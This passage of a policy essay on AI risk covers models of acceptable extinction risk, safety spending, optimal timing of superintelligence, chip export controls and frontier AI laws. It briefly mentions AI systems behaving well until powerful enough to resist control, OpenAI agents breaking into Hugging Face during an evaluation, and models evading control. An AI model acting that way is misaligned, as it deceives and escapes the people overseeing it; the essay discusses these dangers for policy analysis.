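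As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable compared with further consumption, so at some point they should stop running the system. When depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, people should then run the system for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk.

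Under that second assumption, well-being has a maximum. An average American already has six-sevenths of it, so even unlimited wealth could add only the remaining seventh.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting:

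| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays almost the same | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Falls by half | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Falls by three-quarters | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The median risk in the AI Impacts survey was 10 per cent. In the two lower rows, that risk is too high to accept for wealth alone, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Longer life doesn't lose value as extra consumption does, because it directly offsets the risk of death.

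Giving more weight to the future does not always lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent on the middle row. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. But this result assumes that if people turn AI down now, the death rate will stay at today's level for ever. If they could adopt AI later, or find the same cures without it, they would have much less reason to accept the risk. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper, in one also called *The AI Dilemma*, to allow for growth from other sources and for a pause to work on safety. He finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

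### What safety spending has to achieve

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response, mostly through reduced economic activity.

In his main case, he assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction ten years from now, half of which no amount of money can remove. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, and he values only people now alive, at $10 million each. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the optimal share falls to 8.3 per cent. If only a fifth of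 the risk is removable, it falls to 5.9 per cent. Counting future people as well, with a total weight twice that of the present population's remaining lives, raises the optimal share to 29.5 per cent.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

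These recommendations look much too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include the cost of only one year of spending instead of ten. With all ten years included, the first dollar spent against a 1 per cent risk buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 per cent. The best share is then 8.3 per cent of GDP a year for a 5 per cent risk, and 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk. His argument therefore still supports heavy spending for someone who accepts the survey median.

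The result also depends on how much the spending reduces risk, and there is hardly any evidence about that. Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones. They propose a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion. They think it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's assumptions, the same spending would achieve about a twentieth of that reduction.

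Their calculation uses cautious figures for everything else. With up to nine billion people in the world, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to later generations are ignored.

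Very little of this money is for AI, however. Most would pay for defences against disease, including a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their figures, this spending would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. This test is far easier to pass than Jones's. A government could believe that a modest research programme passes it and still doubt that anyone could usefully spend several per cent of GDP.

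### What voters would refuse

Shulman and Thornley think governments should sacrifice roughly as much for safety as ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies, and no more. If losing future generations were an overwhelming moral loss, as the argument from astronomical value holds, even a tiny cut in the risk would justify almost any sacrifice. Governments might then pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous work, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that somebody could restart civilisation. To pay for this, they would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of cures for their diseases.

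No democratic government could keep such a policy, because most voters don't care that much about people who may never exist. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that voters could accept it. They would still let longtermists persuade the public to pay for extra measures, such as refuges that mainly help later generations. This is a sensible limit on public spending, though what voters will accept can change quickly after a disaster or a near miss.

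### Slow adoption and fast growth

Governments can also gain safety by delaying the adoption of a technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy whose industries can adopt a productive technology that may prove harmful, with people learning about the harm over time. In the model, adoption should start slowly and speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt it too fast because they don't bear all the damage. According to the paper's published abstract, applying the same rule to every industry helps but is generally not enough. A regulator might instead let companies use a new AI model to write advertisements well before letting them use it to run a power station.

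Adopting AI gradually is most useful when limited use reveals the danger. A trial in three hospitals can show that a model misreads scans, but not what it would do if it controlled the electricity supply. A system that behaves well until it has enough power would pass every small trial. Slow or uncertain rules can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 per cent after a change in the law threatened to extend manufacturers' liability.

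Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that faster growth could shorten the period of danger. In Aschenbrenner's model, described earlier, the danger eventually passes because richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year for a century, which adds up to a total risk of 9.5 per cent. If faster growth raises the yearly risk to 0.15 per cent but ends the danger after 50 years, the total falls to 7.2 per cent. If it doubled the yearly risk over the same 50 years, the total would be almost unchanged. AI could easily cause such an increase if it produced dangerous abilities before it produced the wealth to defend against them.

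Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that waiting tends to lower total existential risk when AI accounts for a large share of it, and to raise it when that share is small. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent over a century. If that risk is divided evenly across the century, each year of delay adds only about 0.03 percentage points, although the yearly risk could rise as biotechnology spreads.

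### The price of a year's delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* counts all future people and concludes that safety is worth almost any delay. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out the best policy for people already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

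In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once therefore raises average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everybody is above 97 per cent. At a risk of 96 per cent, the average rises from 40 years to 56, even though everyone would almost certainly die immediately. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying, and his later models allow for some of this caution.

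A more realistic choice is whether to launch now or wait a year while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching now is 10 per cent. Bostrom's timing model assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch. Since a launch now would succeed nine times out of ten, waiting lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by 0.9 × 2.5, or 2.25 percentage points. In return, they get an extra year of ordinary life, worth 1/1,400 of the long one, or 0.07 points. To make up for the loss, the delay must cut the risk by about 2.2 points, from 10 per cent to 7.8.

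For a short delay, however, a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, but most people now alive will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's people. At that rate, the break-even fall is only about 0.6 percentage points. The other rows of the table also follow from his formulas, except the last, which uses his 2003 estimate that one percentage point of safety is worth more than ten million years' delay.

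| Assumptions | Fall in risk needed to justify the first year's delay |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's model, 10% starting risk | 2.2 points |
| The same, but people discount the future by 3% a year | 1.9 points |
| The same as the first row, but the starting risk is 50% | 1.2 points |
| The same as the first row, but with today's actual death rate | 0.6 points |
| The same as the first row, but life expectancy rises only to 60 years | 0.6 points |
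| All future people count | Less than 0.0000001 points |

How much progress to give up depends far more on whose interests count than on any of the other assumptions. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival too, but left that out because of length. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

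How long to wait depends on the speed of safety research. Under Bostrom's formula, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is best to launch immediately if research removes 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, because waiting achieves too little. If research removes 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about nine years. If it removes half, four years are enough. An official needs to ask what researchers would do with the extra time and what results would show that the risk had fallen. If nobody can answer, a delay may only postpone the benefits.

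Bostrom expects time to be most valuable just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it, because researchers can then study the actual system. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for some months or a few years. He would base the length of the pause on test results, although the tests in his model often can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

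That plan requires restraint when rivals are close behind and the possible profits are greatest. It also depends on an unreleased system being safe to study, which is harder to believe after the attack on Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. Bostrom acknowledges that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or never end. Those dangers affect how governments could enforce a slowdown, and they could make the risk higher after a delay than before it.

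### Who pays, and why countries spend too little

Bostrom points out that delay is worse for the old and the sick, who may die before a cure arrives, than for the young and healthy, who can wait. Extra consumption is also worth more to poor people, so Jones's model implies that they would accept larger risks for sudden abundance. A government that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off should therefore want AI sooner than these averages suggest.

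That argument works only if the benefits reach poor people. The poor could bear their full share of the extinction risk while the medicines stay expensive and most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. People's views also don't simply follow their age. Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he should be less willing to wait than a 20-year-old, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

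No country has reason to pay for all the safety the world needs. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States. The same cut would be worth about $20 billion to a country of ten million people that values each life as highly. If the measure cost $1 trillion, even the United States would not fund it alone. But if everyone else valued a life at a tenth of the American figure, the measure would still be worth more than $2 trillion to the world, and a coalition could share the cost.

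Developers take even less of the potential harm into account, since they keep much of the profit from a launch and bear little of the harm if it goes wrong. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more. Better safety techniques may then reduce the risk by less than their inventors hope. If a developer is willing to launch at a 5 per cent risk, a technique that cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 5 may persuade it to launch now instead of waiting for something safer. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax would make moving fast more expensive and help to pay for work that no single company or country has enough reason to fund.

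## Controlling the chips used to train advanced AI

A tax on AI chips would work only if governments knew who had the chips and how much they used them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case that governments can find this out, and that compute is therefore easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which any such regulation would affect.

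### Why chips attract regulators

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute. Once somebody publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and plug in. While one developer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

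Sastry and colleagues point to four properties that make AI chips easier to control. Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses it needs planning permission and a large grid connection. The chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can cut off a user. They are easy to count, and one or two companies dominate several steps of their supply chain.

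Counting the chips gives a fair idea of what their owner could train. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they run at 40 per cent of full speed, 20,000 of them perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and complete 10^26 operations in about 145 days.

An inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what is running inside it. It might be training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that answering requests made up 90 per cent of its AI work. Chip controls work much better on training than on use, because running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run them on hardware too small to find, so Sastry and colleagues want governments to act before or during training.

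### From lithography machine to rented chip

Making the most advanced chips requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make chips that other companies, above all Nvidia, have designed. Other firms package and test the chips, and server makers assemble them into machines for data centres. Most AI developers then rent these servers from a cloud company. The market shares below come from Sastry and colleagues and are several years old.

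| Step | Who dominates it | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | License their sale and repair |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 90% of data-centre graphics chips | Require features that report a chip's location |
| Manufacture | TSMC, with about 90% of contract production of advanced chips in 2020 | Make it check who designed each chip and who will get it |
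| Data centres | Cloud companies and some AI developers | Register chips, inspect sites, control grid connections |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, outside China | Require checks on customers and reports of large training runs |

Most of these steps take place outside the United States, but it claims authority over many foreign products because companies make them with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, extended that claim in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which is aimed at manufacturers and packaging firms. Under these rules, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are for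 data centres, and so need a licence, unless an approved designer or other evidence shows otherwise. This makes it harder for a banned company to order its own design through a front company.

### Thresholds, checks and trackers

**Reporting thresholds** determine which developers a law covers, based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier models also uses 10^26. Training on the 20,000 chips described above would pass the EU threshold in about two weeks. Developers can calculate their training compute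 before they start, and the thresholds exempt nearly all of them without anyone testing their models.

**Customer checks** require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify their depositors. The provider already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can estimate the total number of computing operations without reading the customer's data. A customer who splits the work among several providers might escape notice unless all of them report to the same regulator.

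**Export controls** require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and restricted the equipment China would need to make its own. It tightened the rules a year later. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

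**Chip registries** would record each chip's owner and every later sale. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If 1 per cent of registered chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. The records might one day help states verify compliance with a treaty.

**Location checks** can do some of this remotely. In one method, a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, or another device could reply in its place. Even a perfect location check would not reveal that someone in another country was renting the chip.

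Sastry and colleagues also discuss controls inside the chip. Chips could be designed not to link up in large clusters, to stop working when a digital licence expires, or to start a big training run only after several parties approve it. Some nuclear weapons have locks that likewise require approval from more than one party. They call these ideas for chips highly speculative and warn that attackers, or a misaligned AI system, could use a remote off switch to disable computers that people depend on.

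### How quickly a threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold after log 10 / log g years. For a capability that costs 10^26 operations today, the common estimates of g give:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations are enough | Operations needed after three years |
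|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Sixteenfold | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, gives this as a halving of the computation needed every eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need about 1,000 two years later. Hardware also gets about 1.3 times cheaper per operation each year. Cheaper hardware doesn't change the number of operations, but together with the threefold efficiency gain it makes the same training run ten times cheaper in about 20 months.

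*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the sixfold rate by first placing models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks on a common scale. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the score depends on C − D along an S-shaped curve, with a score of 50 per cent when the two are equal. The paper could then estimate how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same level as older ones. No single number really captures what a model can do, according to the paper. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images.

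The highest of the three rates is the median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The post measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the right quantity for judging a threshold. It forecasts a rate of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. At those extremes, 10^25 would be enough after 3.3 years or about five months, respectively. A commenter on the full version of the post considers the estimate too high, partly because newer models may have seen the test questions in training or have had more practice at that kind of test.

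Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds almost all the evidence consistent with the computing power needed for a given capability falling severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, although relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that better data explains more of the gain than better algorithms do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it reconstructed, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. A small developer may therefore benefit less than the yearly rates suggest, and the threshold may remain effective somewhat longer against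 small groups than against large companies.

Other techniques can avoid the threshold without any improvement in training. A model that writes 100 answers and picks the best uses 100 times as much compute per question and often does better, but its training total stays the same. Distillation, which trains a small model on another model's answers, is a bigger problem for the regulator. A developer who uses 10^24 operations to distill a model trained with 10^26 may reproduce many of its abilities while staying below both the European and the American thresholds.

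Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but it would then cover more and more developers of ordinary products. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because the training compute of notable models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Sastry and colleagues accept that training compute is only a rough proxy for capability and expect direct tests to improve on it. A compute threshold works well for identifying the few developers at the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first, but it is poorly suited to keeping an existing capability from spreading.

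### How the controls have held

The American controls at first left a gap for rented chips. A rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't make clear whether this covered rental. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025) that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

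The US government, meanwhile, relaxed its controls on direct sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more recent chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers, with the government to get a quarter of the revenue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips had been approved by 11 May, according to licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released in November. Tencent had approval for 150,000. If those were all H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than three weeks. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. So far, the approvals have mattered less for the computing power they gave China than as a sign of how easily a government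 can reverse its own policy.

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how hard the controls are to enforce. The company was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. He says he never believed she was a spy. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts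 what suppliers may sell them.

The department had tried to close the rental gap a week earlier with a new rule. The bureau's statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. The rule also applies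 to chips already in place, so data centres that serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about 13 months to perform 10^25, so the limit is far below what a frontier developer needs today. But even at the threefold rate, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations to train would, in three years, take those 750 chips less than five months. A low limit therefore makes sense if the aim is to control capabilities and not just the largest training runs. Companies might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several data centres. The rule adds these together only if the centres share their work, which they would have to do to train one model.

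A court might strike down part of the rule. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would have given it the missing authority, but Congress never passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law supports the whole rule. The bureau also claims that the 2023 wording already covered rental, which would mean some past deals were illegal.

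Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, as of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some other way to monitor stocks. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools, although lawmakers have softened its ban on repairs so that companies such as ASML could apply for permission.

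Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Days before the agreement, Nvidia announced that some of its overseas cloud customers would have to install Nvidia software that can report a chip's location for government audits. That weakens the companies' objection. But auditors would be relying on software from a company that profits from the chip sales, so they would need an independent way to check it.

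### Objections and replies

Export controls can cause long delays even when some chips are smuggled. If a developer wants 100,000 chips and can smuggle only 10,000, a training run that would have taken one month takes ten, provided the chips can work together at all. Critics can still cite smuggling as evidence that the controls don't work. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that after Huang testified in private on 1 December, a member of the committee said he had accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that get through. Smuggling is a much bigger problem for a rule meant to stop anyone from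 obtaining a small, dangerous model, because a few hundred chips may be enough.

Huang mainly argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. Huawei was already selling phones with a fairly advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023. If China builds its own complete supply chain, the United States will lose its leverage, and foreign inspectors will find it harder to count the chips. But Sastry and colleagues cite the counterargument that China was working towards independence long before the 2022 controls. More Nvidia sales would keep China dependent only if its government allowed it. Those sales would also give Chinese developers more compute until domestic production catches up.

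A stronger objection is that the controls burden harmless work. Under the November rule, a Brazilian weather service needs a licence to import advanced chips even for harmless uses, while a company with an American parent needs only a supplier that files monthly reports. Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), expects immediate disruption for chip designers in countries such as Israel unless they already have approval. Customer checks can also expose trade secrets and private activity. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, and regularly reviewing which chips still need control. That advice is sound, but it becomes harder to follow as dangerous capabilities need less compute, because regulators then have to choose between monitoring many more people and letting the capabilities spread.

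Finally, governments may use safety as a cover for rivalry with other states. The American government is fairly open about its other aims. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that its controls restricted China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 measures as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry. Taking a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales also had no clear safety benefit.

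Export controls with military aims can still reduce existential risk. They may leave fewer developers at the frontier and give the leaders enough of a lead to slow down when a model looks dangerous. However, the controls don't require American companies to use their lead that way, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company. The controls may also deepen the mistrust that hinders an agreement with China. Governments that want chip controls to serve safety would have to apply reporting and location checks to their own companies as well as to their rivals'.

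## Setting and enforcing limits on AI developers

Chip controls can keep a company from training a large model, but they don't limit what a company builds with chips it already has. In most industries, the threat of lawsuits restrains companies to some degree. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes has to compensate the people it injures, so it has a reason to test the brakes first.

### Why lawsuits are not enough

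Liability deters a company only from harm that it could afford to pay for. If a developer is worth $1 trillion and damages are $10 million per death, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost the company everything it has. It would lose no more if ten million people died, so liability gives it no extra reason to guard against the larger disaster.

Lawsuits could not make a developer pay for causing extinction, because no victims, courts or company would remain. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is $8 trillion, valuing each life at $10 million. A developer worth $1 trillion would itself expect to lose only $100 million, so on financial grounds it would reject a $200 million precaution that removed the entire risk. Its managers also want to survive, but in Binder's model of deployment, people who care only about their own survival still accept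 too much risk.

Courts could make companies pay extra damages for small accidents that reveal a large danger. This would help with dangers that cause small accidents first, but not with a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it, because there would be no earlier accident to sue over.

Lawsuits are better suited to lesser harms than to existential ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two American bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. A business hacked by an agent still exists afterward and can add up its losses, but rules against existential harm have to work before the harm occurs.

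### From a named danger to a decision to stop

Frontier laws and company policies mostly draw on the same procedure, though few include every step:

1. Name the dangerous ability. "Good at hacking" is too vague to test, whereas evaluators can find out whether a model breaks into well-defended systems without human help.
2. Set a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer that waits for the test results will be tempted to draw the line just above its new model.
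3. Test the model during training and again before release, with the tools that a real attacker would have.
4. Apply safeguards, such as filters on requests, monitoring of users, and isolated networks for the model's own work.
5. Write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
6. Give outside auditors the records and access they need to check the case.
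7. Report serious incidents to an authority that can investigate and warn others.
8. Stop using or developing the model if the safety case fails.

The simplest safety case is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Once it can, the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with an attack, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of what gets past it. Out of 10,000 attempts, about ten will succeed if the two safeguards fail independently, but about 100 will succeed if whatever fools the filter also fools the reviewers. An auditor might therefore do better to question whether the safeguards fail independently than to check either percentage.

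Somebody also has to define "safe enough". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill on the most advanced models, would accept safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Under this standard, a full licence in the earlier licensing example would pass on the sceptic's estimate but fail on the pessimist's. The bill doesn't specify whose estimate counts, so the result would depend largely on the organisations that the government licenses to make the assessment.

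### Which harms the rules cover

American rules on frontier models deal mostly with catastrophes. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act covers foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A risk counts only if the model contributes to it by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. California's SB 53 has nearly the same definition.

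The EU's AI Act is much broader. It covers serious effects of the most capable general-purpose models on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it also regulates uses of AI such as hiring software. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for companies to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to make sure their models don't break into computer systems (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The accord sets no minimum amount of damage.

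| Rule and status in December 2026 | Harm covered | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe and other harms** | | |
| EU AI Act, in force in stages, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society; also harm from particular uses of AI | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents; the European Commission can fine them or restrict a model |
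| **Security threats of any size** | | |
| White House Accord, voluntary | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access to computer systems | Technical controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee |
| **Catastrophe only** | | |
| California's SB 53, in force | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; developers report critical incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers get protection |
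| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | A published framework, registration and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, enacted | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Trahan's office groups it with the Californian and New York laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Much the same as California's | Frameworks, yearly audits, licensed verifiers, incident reports within 72 hours and obedience to emergency orders |

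A threshold of 50 deaths is far below extinction, so the catastrophe-only laws take effect well before humanity is in danger. Their weakness is the phrase "a single incident". If people handed control to AI systems one decision at a time, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, there might never be an incident that met the definition. The EU's reference to society as a whole could cover that process, but regulators would have trouble proving which model had caused it.

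### What the FRONTIER Act would add

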